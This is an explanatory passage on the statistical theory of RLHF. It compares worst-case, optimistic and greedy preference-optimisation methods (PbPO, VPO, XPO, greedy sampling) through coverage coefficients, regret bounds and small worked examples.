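Suppose the best fit in the example is right about A and B, but C is actually worse than A by 1.65, the most the set allows. The best fit then overrates C by 2.34, and the greedy policy, which answers C, loses 1.65 compared with answering A. The worst-case policy answers C only 5.6% of the time, so it loses 0.09, well within the bound of 0.42.

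If the fitted rewards are exactly right, the greedy policy loses nothing, while the worst-case policy loses 0.65 compared with always answering C. The bound against that competitor is 2.38, so it gives almost no guarantee. The worst-case policy does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well, but it may miss a better one that they hardly cover.

### A case where more data do not help the greedy method

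Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy method can fail no matter how many comparisons it is given. Their example has four responses, here called P, Q, S and T. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every response.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| Q | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| S | (0, 0) | 0 |
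| T | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data contain $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ between P and Q and one between Q and S. Q is worse than S but has a 27% chance of winning their comparison. If Q wins, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive, which makes P look better than T. The greedy policy then answers P or Q, and its reward is at least 1 lower than T's. More comparisons between P and Q cannot correct the mistake, because both have the first feature and it cancels out. Zhu and colleagues put the expected loss at 0.1 or more for every $n>1$.

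The worst-case policy does much better, with a loss that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. P and Q differ only in the second feature, as do T and S, so the $n-1$ comparisons between P and Q also measure the gap between T and S, even though no comparison includes T. Only one comparison gives information about the first feature, so P and Q have low worst-case values.

This depends on the linear reward. If each response had its own parameter, the same data would carry no information about T.

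For linear rewards in general, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss against any competitor by the size of the ellipsoid multiplied by

$$\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u},$$

where $u$ is the competitor's average feature vector minus the reference vector. This factor is small if the comparisons have tested the direction $u$ often. They also prove a lower bound. Among problems in which the factor is at most $\Lambda$ for the best policy, every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem, provided that $n$ is large enough. The worst-case method matches this rate when the range of rewards is fixed.

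### The coverage coefficient

Zhan and colleagues extend the guarantee to likelihood sets and to reward models that need not be linear. Let

$$e_r(y,y')=\big[r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big]-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]$$

be the error that $r$ makes on the gap between two responses. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the coverage coefficient of a competitor $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_b}\,[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\,[e_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

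The numerator is a reward model's average error in comparing the competitor's responses with the baseline's. The denominator is its typical error on the kinds of pair that labellers compared. A large coefficient means that some reward model in the class can be badly wrong about the competitor and still nearly right on the compared pairs. The coefficient is infinite if a reward model can be wrong about the competitor without any error on those pairs, and zero if the competitor is the baseline itself.

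The guarantee follows from the three-line argument in a few more steps:

1. The loss against $\pi$ is at most the numerator for the reward model least favourable to $\pi$, so it is at most $C(\pi)$ times that model's typical error on the compared pairs.
2. A reward model in the confidence set fits the labels nearly as well as the true reward does. Its predicted preference probabilities must therefore be close to the true ones on average, with a squared error of order $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n$. Here $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and for linear rewards $\log\mathcal N$ is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.
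3. Dividing an error in probability by the smallest slope of the logistic function bounds the error in the reward gap. Write $\kappa$ for one over that slope.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$V_*(\pi)-V_*(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

for some unspecified constant $c$. The theorem assumes independent comparisons, bounded rewards and realisability. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is expensive: it is 22 if reward gaps can reach 3 and 150 if they can reach 5, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square.

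In the A, B, C example, with B as the baseline and pairs drawn in a ratio of 100 to 3, the coefficient is 1.01 for always answering A and 5.9 for always answering C. Matching C to a given accuracy therefore takes about 34 times as many comparisons as matching A.

A cruder bound applies when the baseline is the distribution of one of the compared responses. Then $C(\pi)$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between the competitor's probability of giving a response and the probability that the response appears in the data as the other half of a pair. If the competitor always gives a response that appears as the other half once in 10,000 pairs, the coefficient is at most 100. The coefficient can be much smaller when the reward model generalises from similar responses, as it did for T.

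Zhan and colleagues show that covering each token is not enough. This is inconvenient for language models, because most tokens are common even when a whole response is rare. In a two-token version of their construction, the possible responses are 00, 01, 10 and 11, but labellers only ever see 01 and 10. One candidate reward counts the ones in a response and another counts the zeros. Both give 01 and 10 a reward of 1, so every label is a coin flip and no amount of data can separate the two candidates.

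But 11 is best under one candidate and 00 under the other. Any policy's losses under the two add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 under one of them, even though the data contain both tokens in both positions. With 01 as the baseline, the worst-case policy can stay at 01 and lose exactly 1 under either candidate, which is the lowest worst-case loss any method can guarantee.

### The price of a larger radius

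All these guarantees require the true reward to be in the set, which favours a large radius. But a larger radius also adds less favourable reward models, so fewer policies beat the baseline under all of them. In the example, with B as the baseline, the exact likelihood set gives these choices.

| Radius ζ | Chosen policy | Worst-case gain over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | A, with 13% on C | 0.67 |
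| 1.92 | A, with 5.6% on C | 0.45 |
| 5.74 | A, with 3.1% on C | 0.15 |
| 18.5 | B | 0 |

A radius of zero gives the greedy method, whose predicted gain of 1.54 has no guarantee. Any radius below 0.17 rules out A and C being equally good. If they were, C would still win at least two of three comparisons half the time, so such a set is far too small. Once the radius exceeds about 8.4, the policy always chooses B, even though A won 70 of 100 comparisons.

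The last row uses the radius from Jia's formula with its unknown constant set to 1. For a language model, the same formula gave a radius large enough to admit a reward model that scores every response equally. No policy beats the baseline under that reward model, so the baseline already maximises the worst-case objective without any training. A useful radius for a language model therefore has to be much smaller, and has to be found by tuning or a sharper analysis.

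### One worst reward or a penalty on every response

A method can also apply caution to each response separately, rather than look for one reward model that is bad for the whole policy. It can give each response its own lowest plausible reward, or subtract an uncertainty penalty from the response's fitted reward, and then maximise the average. Liu and colleagues describe both approaches in earlier theory.

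With the same confidence set, the response-by-response version is always at least as conservative. The average of the separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(r(y)-V_r(\pi_b)\big)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-V_r(\pi_b)\big].$$

The left side can use a different reward model for each response, so it combines the responses' worst scores even if no single model in the set could produce them all. The right side must use one reward model for every response.

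For the policy that puts 5.6% probability on C, taking the minimum reward separately for each response gives an average of 0.36, compared with 0.45 under the worst single reward model. The first figure is a weighted average of the responses' minimum rewards, so mixing responses can never raise it above the highest of those minimums, and the response-by-response method would answer A every time.

The same thing happens in the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive for linear rewards. Their worst case takes the policy's average feature vector, subtracts the reference vector, and penalises the policy by a multiple of the length of the difference, on a scale set by the data matrix. Penalising each response separately applies the same multiple to the average of the individual lengths, which is never smaller, because differences that point in opposite directions cancel when the vectors are averaged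 but not when their lengths are.

The difference grows when a policy answers many prompts. Take 100 unrelated prompts, each with its own A and B and the same 70 wins in 100, and a policy that always answers A. The fitted gain is 0.85 on each prompt. In the quadratic approximation, separate intervals that all hold together with 95% probability must allow for an error of 0.76 on each prompt, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.09. A joint confidence set at the same 95% level needs a radius of about 62, because it has 100 parameters. But that radius limits the total loss of fit across all 100 prompts, so no reward model in the set can lower the average gain by more than 0.24, which leaves a guaranteed average gain of 0.60.

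That larger figure is a guarantee only about the average across prompts. The policy may do worse than the baseline on a particular prompt if gains on other prompts make up for it. Intervals that hold for every prompt at once can rule this out, which may matter if a bad answer to one prompt would be harmful.

Separate penalties also fit more easily into ordinary training, because they only change each response's score and PPO can then run as usual. The worst reward for a whole policy changes as the policy changes, so training has to keep recomputing it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents AdvPO, an adversarial method that reduces computation by estimating uncertainty from only the reward model's last layer. In experiments on two standard preference datasets, AdvPO reduced over-optimisation without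 the need to train several reward models.

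## When the policy collects its own data, should it assume the worst, the best or neither?

Worst-case training suits a fixed set of comparisons, because nothing the policy does can add to the data. In online RLHF, the policy's own responses become the next comparisons, so a policy that avoids uncertain responses never learns about them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the central tension of online learning as the need to balance exploration, which gathers new information, against exploitation, which uses what the learner already has.

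In the three-response example, with A as the baseline and a radius of 1.92, the interval for C minus A runs from −1.65 to 3.76. Moving any probability from A to C might therefore lower the reward, so the worst-case policy always answers A. If labellers compare two responses sampled from this policy, both are A. The label carries no information, the confidence set doesn't change, and the same thing happens in the next round. If C is better than A by 0.69, the best-fit estimate, the policy loses 0.69 in every round and 690 over a thousand rounds. This total is the regret, which is the true reward lost relative to the best policy, summed over training rounds.

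With B as the baseline, the worst-case policy gave C a probability of 5.6%, so A would occasionally be compared with C. But C got even this small probability only because the gap between A and B was also uncertain. With a hundred times as many comparisons of A with B and the same win rate, C's probability falls to about 0.6%.

Sixty more comparisons of C with A would probably settle the question. If C wins 40 of them, its record is 42 out of 63, and the interval for C minus A becomes 0.18 to 1.24, entirely above zero. If C wins 20, the interval is −1.16 to −0.12, entirely below zero. An even split would leave zero inside the interval, but the gap would be small, so the choice would matter little. The trial also risks only a limited, one-time loss of reward. If C is worse than A by 0.62, the best fit after 20 wins, sixty trial answers lose about 37 in total.

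An online method therefore needs comparisons that pure pessimism does not supply. It can collect them with a second policy, favour uncertain responses, or rely on the randomness that the KL penalty leaves in the policy.

### One policy to answer, another to collect data

PbPO keeps the worst-case objective for the policy it is training and uses a second policy to explore. Jia's theoretical algorithm starts from the supervised model with no comparisons.

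1. The policy from the previous round becomes the baseline $\pi_b$.
2. The algorithm chooses an enhancer policy, which it uses only to generate responses for comparison:

$$\pi_e=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \Big\|\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_b}\big[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big]\Big\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}},\qquad \Sigma_k=\lambda I+\sum_{s<k}z_sz_s^\top,$$

where $z_s$ is the feature difference in comparison $s$ and $\|u\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ stands for $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$.

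3. The algorithm draws a prompt, samples one response from the enhancer and one from the baseline, and obtains a label for the pair.
4. It adds the pair to the data and rebuilds the confidence set from all the comparisons so far.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the baseline. This policy becomes the baseline of the next round.

The enhancer's objective is large when its responses differ from the baseline's in a direction that past comparisons have hardly tested. The objective contains no reward, so Jia calls this step reward-agnostic exploration. It uses the average feature difference, although the labeller sees only one sampled pair. This does no harm, because the mean of a squared length is never below the squared length of the mean, so a sampled pair is on average at least as informative as the average difference.

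Suppose each response in the example has its own parameter and $\lambda$ is very small. With A as the baseline, the objective is 1/100 for B and 1/3 for C, the inverse of each response's number of comparisons. The enhancer therefore answers C, and the labeller compares C with A, while the worst-case policy keeps answering A. Once the interval for C minus A lies above zero, C is better than A under every plausible reward model, so the worst-case step moves all the probability from A to C at once. If the interval falls below zero instead, the policy stays at A.

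Suppose the switch comes after C and A have been compared 63 times. C is now the baseline, and the enhancer picks B because the gap between B and C is the least certain, with an objective of 1/63 + 1/100 against 1/63 for A. But every reward model in the set already ranks B last. An enhancer that ignores rewards will use labels on responses that the data have already shown to be poor. Jia's regret does not count the poor quality of these responses, since it sums only the losses of the worst-case policy. Leaving it out is reasonable when paid labellers read the enhancer's responses, but less so when the comparisons come from users who wanted a good answer.

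The design works because the enhancer selects the policy whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. When that uncertainty is small, it is small for every policy, including the best one. By the three-line argument, the worst-case policy's loss against the best policy is at most the error in the best policy's gain over the baseline, so this loss is small too. Jia turns this into a bound on total regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

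By the same reasoning, a greedy main policy would have the same guarantee as the worst-case policy if an enhancer collected the data. Suppose the confidence set is an ellipsoid of radius $\rho$ around the best fit, and let $L$ be the length that the enhancer has maximised. Two reward models in the set can disagree about any policy's gain over the baseline by at most $2\rho L$, which bounds the worst-case policy's loss. A greedy policy's loss is at most the sum of two errors of the best fit, one in estimating the best policy's gain and one in estimating the greedy policy's own. Each error is at most $\rho L$, so the loss is again at most $2\rho L$. The worst-case step does add protection against getting worse from one round to the next, which can happen to a greedy policy whenever a few unlucky labels skew the fit.

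The two-policy design is older than PbPO. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace the enhancer to work by Xiong and colleagues in 2023 and Ye and colleagues in 2024. Jia also credits Zhan and colleagues with reward-agnostic collection. In one experiment, Jia removes the worst-case step, so that each round fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. Jia describes this version as similar to the method of Xiong and colleagues. PbPO thus differs from the earlier work mainly in its pessimistic objective.

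Jia calls the worst-case step "reward-aware exploration & exploitation", but describes its effect more accurately as conservative improvement over the baseline. The step does not favour responses because their rewards are uncertain, and all the exploration in the theoretical algorithm comes from the enhancer.

### Acting on the best plausible reward

Optimism lets a single policy both collect informative data and answer well. The policy acts as if the most favourable plausible reward were true, so it favours an untested response until the preference labels lower that response's estimated reward. If C deserves its high estimate, the policy is right to answer C; otherwise, the comparisons soon bring the estimate down.

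The textbook way to do this is to compute an upper confidence limit for each response, which is hard for a neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid confidence sets altogether. Their method, VPO, bends the reward estimate itself. It chooses the reward model that minimises

$$-\ell(r)\;-\;s\,\alpha\,J^\star(r),\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{online}\\-1&\text{offline.}\end{cases}$$

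Here $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons, $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $J^\star(r)$ is the highest KL-regularised value that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. The adjustment shifts the fit towards reward models with a high $J^\star(r)$ when $s=+1$, which makes the method optimistic, and towards those with a low $J^\star(r)$ when $s=-1$, which makes it pessimistic.

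The unidentified constant is a problem here too, because adding 10 to every reward raises $J^\star$ by 10 without changing the fit to the preference data. Cen and colleagues therefore require the rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, which serves much the same purpose as PbPO's baseline.

Suppose the calibration policy always answers B, there is no KL penalty, and $\alpha=0.5$. The best fit puts the reward of C minus that of A at 0.69. The optimistic fit raises this gap to 1.61, and the pessimistic fit lowers it to 0, making A and C equally good. The well-tested gap between A and B is 0.85 in the best fit and barely changes, rising to 0.87 in the optimistic fit and falling to 0.82 in the pessimistic one. The same small push shifts an estimate much more where the likelihood is flat than where it is steep, so VPO responds to uncertainty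 without computing it.

The strength of the optimism still matters. If C had won only one of its three comparisons with A, the best fit would rank A first, but a useful optimistic method should still try C. In this example, VPO does so only if $\alpha$ is above 1.

For a language model, $J^\star$ looks expensive, since it contains a maximum over policies. The formula behind DPO removes it. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$, then $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ has the same value for every response $y$ to a given prompt. Averaging it over the calibration policy's responses therefore gives the same answer as averaging it over those of $\pi_r$, and the reward term drops out because its calibration average is zero:

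$$J^\star(r)=-\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The VPO loss is then the DPO loss plus

$$s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising this term pushes probability away from the calibration policy's responses online and towards them offline. In each online round, the algorithm samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a label and minimises the loss over all comparisons so far.

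Cen and colleagues prove that the regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\,2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{m\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They assume linear rewards with $d$ features and parameters of length at most $B$, and $m$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the calibration policy to its probability under the reference policy. The regret here includes the KL penalty, so the best policy is the one with the highest penalised reward. A bound that grows as $\sqrt T$ means that the average loss per round goes to zero.

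But the factor in front is very large, about 160,000 ($e^{12}$) when $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on the average loss falls below 1 only after about 26 billion rounds per feature. The theorem also sets $\alpha$ to at most 0.000006 for 10,000 rounds and 4,096 features, which is far too small to change the estimates in the example. A practical version needs a much larger $\alpha$ than the theorem covers.

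*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, a close relative of VPO, at about the same time. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then adds to the DPO loss a multiple of the log-probability that the new policy gives to the reference responses drawn so far. Minimising this sum shifts probability from familiar responses to unfamiliar ones. Cen and colleagues interpret XPO as VPO with a different calibration policy. XPO's guarantee covers general reward functions and responses generated token by token, and Xie and colleagues point out that it avoids the VPO bound's exponential dependence on the KL coefficient.

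*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) also adds an optimism term to the reward-fitting objective and rewrites the result as a loss on the policy. The paper tests this method, SELM, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but according to Xie and colleagues, SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs.

### What happens without deliberate exploration

Much online training has no exploration mechanism. Online DPO, for example, samples both responses from the current policy and refits. Xie and colleagues show that this can fail even with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that makes online DPO fail for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With some fixed probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy it produces in those rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best. This period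 is about 260 rounds for $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$.

In this construction, the reference policy assigns the better response such a low probability that sampling never produces it, so it is never labelled. New data do not help as long as they contain only responses the policy already produces.

Yet greedy methods work well in many experiments, and Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the KL penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula for the KL-regularised policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. A greedy policy can therefore still give every response that the reference policy gives.

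Suppose C had won only one of its three comparisons, so that the best fit ranks it below A, and let the reference policy give each response a third of the time. With $\beta=1$, the greedy policy still gives C 26% of the time, so new comparisons will soon expose any error in the estimate. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives C 0.1% of the time. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so it explores by accident, and this exploration disappears as the penalty weakens.

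The algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse samples one response from the greedy policy and one from the reference policy, fits the maximum-likelihood reward to all the comparisons, and makes the corresponding KL-regularised policy the next greedy policy. It computes no bonus and no confidence set. For the Bradley-Terry model they bound its KL-regularised regret by a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\,D\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

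where $N$ is the number of candidate reward models and $D$ is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner that has seen the earlier ones. They obtain the same rate for general preferences, in which people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no reward function exists.

Growth with $\log T$ is much slower than growth with $\sqrt T$. At 10,000 rounds the two are about 9 and 100. The rates differ because the regret measures different things with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a small error in the reward can switch the policy from the best response to another, and the loss is proportional to the size of the errors. With the penalty, the policy shifts smoothly, and its loss is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, where $\pi^\star$ is the policy for the true reward. This loss is roughly quadratic in the error.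 For example, if A and C are the only responses, with equal reference probabilities, a true gap of 0.69 and $\beta=1$, overestimating the gap by 0.5 gives a loss of 0.024. Overestimating it by 0.25 gives a loss of 0.0065, about a quarter as much. Errors shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, so their squares shrink as $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over the rounds grows as $\log T$.

The result is consistent with the failure of online DPO. For $\beta=0.1$ the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, and for $\beta=0.05$ it is nearly 500 million. In both papers, the disadvantage of not exploring can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, but the papers focus on different ranges of $\beta$.

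Wu and colleagues test their claim in simulations with six fixed responses, five-dimensional features and $\beta=1$. Greedy sampling had similar regret to methods with an optimism bonus, though slightly higher towards the end. With $\beta=1$, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as before, so exploration matters least in this setting.

### Bonuses, sensitivity and other penalties

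The same team later asked what happens with penalties other than the KL divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, consider penalties of the form $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))]$ for a convex function $f$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual KL penalty. The best policy becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;h\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

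where $h$ is the inverse of the derivative $f'$ and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

One of their two algorithms is optimistic. It compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and adds to the fitted reward a bonus that is large where plausible reward models disagree. The regret bound is of order

$$\frac{c_f}{\beta}\,D\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The constant $c_f$ is 1 for the KL penalty, so for $\beta=0.1$ the optimistic bound has a factor of 10 where the greedy bound has 22,000. These are upper bounds, and the greedy bound may be loose, so the gap does not prove that greedy methods perform badly. But the failure of online DPO shows that some exponential factor is real. The drawback of the bonus is the computation needed to search, in every round, for the reward models that disagree most.

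Their other algorithm does not need this search. An error in the reward does harm only to the extent that it changes the policy, and the slope $h'$ measures how strongly a response's probability reacts to a change in its reward. The algorithm therefore samples responses for comparison in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,h'$. In case the fitted reward is badly wrong, it sometimes draws the pair from two tilted versions of this distribution instead, one favouring high fitted rewards and the other low ones. The loss of the resulting policy falls as $1/T$, though Wu and colleagues prove this only in the limit of many rounds.

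For the KL penalty, $h$ is an exponential, which is its own derivative, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,h'$ is the current policy. Sampling from the current policy therefore already concentrates comparisons where errors do the most damage. This is another reason greedy collection does well under a KL penalty, but it may not apply to other penalties.

The constant $c_f$ is the largest value of $h'/h$, which depends on $u$, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. For the KL penalty with an added chi-squared term, which Huang and colleagues proposed to counter over-optimisation, $h'/h$ equals $1/(1+2u)$. The added term therefore brings the constant below 1, though only slightly if the policy makes some response very rare. For the forward KL divergence, $h'/h$ equals $u$, so the constant grows with the largest proportional increase in any response's probability. In simulations with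 ten responses, the chi-squared mixture did better than plain KL, sampling by sensitivity did better than the bonus, and greedy sampling was competitive.

### A regret that stops growing

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves the most favourable result for greedy training, which is that under certain conditions total regret stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. The paper's greedy method samples both responses from the current KL-regularised policy.

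Kang's result concerns a different regret, the gap in true reward between the best response and the one that the fitted reward ranks first. If the fitted reward correctly ranks C above A, this regret is zero, even if the KL penalty makes the policy answer A a third of the time. This is the right measure for someone who will use the reward model to select a single answer, for instance by best-of-$n$ sampling, but it does not measure the quality of the answers that the policy gives during training or afterwards.

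Besides realisability, Kang imposes two conditions on the class of reward models:

- **C1:** the class is compact, which roughly means that finitely many reward models can approximate all the others to any given accuracy, and rewards vary continuously with the response.
- **C2:** under every reward model in the class, and for practically every prompt, one response is best and leads all the others by at least a fixed margin.

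Under C2, a fitted reward model either ranks the right response first or is wrong by at least a minimum amount. A model that is wrong by that much must also predict the labels worse, by some margin $g$ per comparison, so the probability that it still fits $t$ labels best falls exponentially with $t$. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, so the regret is bounded.

This argument requires the comparisons to stay informative as the policy changes, and the KL penalty ensures that they do. If centred rewards have size at most $B$, every response keeps at least $e^{-2B/\beta}$ of its reference probability, and every pair of responses keeps at least $e^{-4B/\beta}$. The proof then squares the information margin, so the time before the exponential decay takes effect grows as $e^{8B/\beta}/g^2$. With $B=1$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.1$, the formula gives about 280 million rounds. Lowering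 $\beta$ to 0.1 multiplies this by $e^{72}$, so the regret bound is finite but too large to be useful in practice.

C2 is also far more restrictive than it looks. Jia's class contains every linear reward up to a given size, including the one that gives all responses the same score, for which the margin is zero. More generally, if a class contains one reward model that ranks A first, another that ranks C first, and all the weighted averages of the two, then at least one average has a tie for first place and so a margin of zero. C2 therefore excludes the usual linear classes whenever the best response is in doubt. Kang defends C2 on the ground that people can hardly tell nearly equal responses apart. This is plausible for the true reward, but the proof needs the margin for every candidate reward model.

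Kang's simulation illustrates both points. With six responses and values of $1/\beta$ from 1 to 3, the regret levels off after about 100 rounds, far sooner than the bound requires. The true reward has a margin of 0.27 because the problem was selected by searching through 47 random ones for a margin of at least 0.2. However, the fitted class includes the reward that scores all responses equally, so C2 does not hold and the theorem does not apply. Something other than C2 must explain why the regret levels off so early, perhaps just the margin of the true reward.

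Kang proves that, under the same conditions, the error also falls exponentially when all the comparisons come from the reference policy, so the fast rate does not require online collection. The theorem in effect assumes that every response worth knowing about already appears often enough in the reference policy's output.

### How far must the policy move?

| Method | Responses compared | Reward the policy acts on | What the regret measures | Growth with $T$ | Factor from $\beta$ |
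|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbPO (Jia) | enhancer and previous policy | worst plausible | reward of the main policy | $\sqrt T$ | none |
| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | both from current policy | optimistic fit | reward minus KL penalty | $\sqrt T$ | $e^{B/\beta}$ |
| Optimism bonus (Wu and colleagues, 2026) | current and previous policy | best fit plus bonus | reward minus penalty | $\log T$ | $1/\beta$ |
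| Greedy (Wu and colleagues, 2025) | current and reference policy | best fit | reward minus KL penalty | $\log T$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ |
| Greedy (Kang) | both from current policy | best fit | top-ranked response only | constant | $e^{8B/\beta}$ |

The regrets in the table are different quantities, so their growth rates can't be used to rank the methods. PbPO's objective has no KL penalty, so its best policy may favour responses that the reference policy almost never produces. That makes it a harder target than the best policy near the reference.

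The choice depends mainly on how often the reference policy already gives the responses we hope to find. Suppose we collect 9,600 comparisons on a single prompt, as many as Jia's main experiments collect over all their prompts. A response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time will turn up about 190 times among the 19,200 sampled responses. Greedy training will sample it, so a bonus or an enhancer would mostly add overhead. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries has only a 2% chance of turning up at all. Greedy training will almost certainly miss it, and so will worst-case training on the policy's own responses.

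Finding such a response takes deliberate exploration, through either optimism or an enhancer. The search uses computation but no labels, which helps when labels are the main expense. But an enhancer can distinguish an untested response only by its features. If a correct proof has nearly the same features as the many wrong ones that labellers have already seen, the enhancer will not favour it.

The choice also affects who reads the exploratory responses. An optimistic main policy produces responses whose reward is uncertain, and users would receive them if training ran on live traffic. If a separate enhancer policy does the exploring, developers can show those responses only to labellers and keep the main policy cautious.

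Once data collection ends, developers have to choose the policy they release from a fixed set of comparisons, as in offline training. If that policy tries an uncertain response, no new label will be collected to correct a mistake. Even a developer who collects data optimistically or greedily therefore has a reason to choose the final policy by its worst case.

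## What does the regret bound promise, and how is it proved?

PbPO trains its main policy against the worst plausible reward and leaves exploration to the enhancer. Jia proves that the main policy's average loss of true reward nevertheless goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. If $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the highest true reward and $\pi_k$ is the main policy chosen in round $k$, the regret over $K$ rounds is

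$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_*(\pi^\star)-V_*(\pi_k)\big].$$

### The bounds

Each round collects one comparison. The true reward is linear in $d$ features of length at most 1, with parameters $\theta$ of length at most $B$, and $\kappa$ is again one over the smallest slope of the logistic function on the reward gaps that these limits allow. With a radius of order $d\log(Bk/\delta)$ in round $k$, Jia's Theorem 1 gives, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

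$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le c_1\,\gamma\,B\,\kappa\,d\,\sqrt K\,\log(BK/\delta),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4K}{c_2d^2\log(K/\delta)}\Big)},$$

for unspecified constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The logarithms grow slowly, so the important part is $\kappa d\sqrt K$. The average loss per round is then of order $\kappa d/\sqrt K$.

Jia also bounds the regret for token-level rewards on responses of $H$ tokens, and proves lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Without constants and logarithms, the results are:

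| Reward model | Upper bound for PbPO | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | $\kappa d\sqrt K$ | $d\sqrt K$ |
| One score per token | $\kappa dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $dH\sqrt K$ |

The lower bound for one score per response comes from a problem in which the algorithm must guess the signs of the true weights. Every feature of a response is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and every true weight is $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$, so the best response is the one whose signs all match those of the weights. Jia sets $\Delta=\tfrac12\sqrt{d/K}$, because larger weights would be easier to detect and smaller ones would reduce the regret from each wrong sign. With this choice, any algorithm gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average, so its total regret is at least $d\sqrt K/4$. The weight vector can have length at most $B$, so the result requires $K\ge d^2/(4B^2)$.

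Jia calls the upper bounds nearly optimal, which is right about how the response-level regret grows with $d$ and $K$, but the lower bounds don't contain $\kappa$. In the guessing problem, no reward gap exceeds $d/\sqrt K$. When $K$ is large, this is close to zero, where the logistic function is steepest, so the problem gives no information about whether $\kappa$ is necessary.

The missing $\kappa$ matters a great deal for token-level rewards, although Jia describes the $\kappa\sqrt H$ difference between the two bounds as a small gap. If each token's parameters can have length $B=1$, the total rewards of two 500-token responses can differ by 1,000, which makes $\kappa$ about $e^{1000}$. To keep the difference in total reward within 2, $B$ would have to be at most 1/500.

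### From regret to uncertainty

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward is in the confidence set in every round. The three-line argument then bounds the loss in round $k$ by the error of a single reward model on the best policy's responses, measured against the baseline's. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters of the reward model in the set that is least favourable to $\pi^\star$, and let $u_k$ be the average feature difference between a response from $\pi^\star$ and one from the baseline. For linear rewards,

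$$V_*(\pi^\star)-V_*(\pi_k)\ \le\ (\theta^\star-\theta_k)^\top u_k .$$

The main policy no longer appears on the right side. The remaining step is to show that an error in the parameters cannot keep pointing in the same direction as $u_k$.

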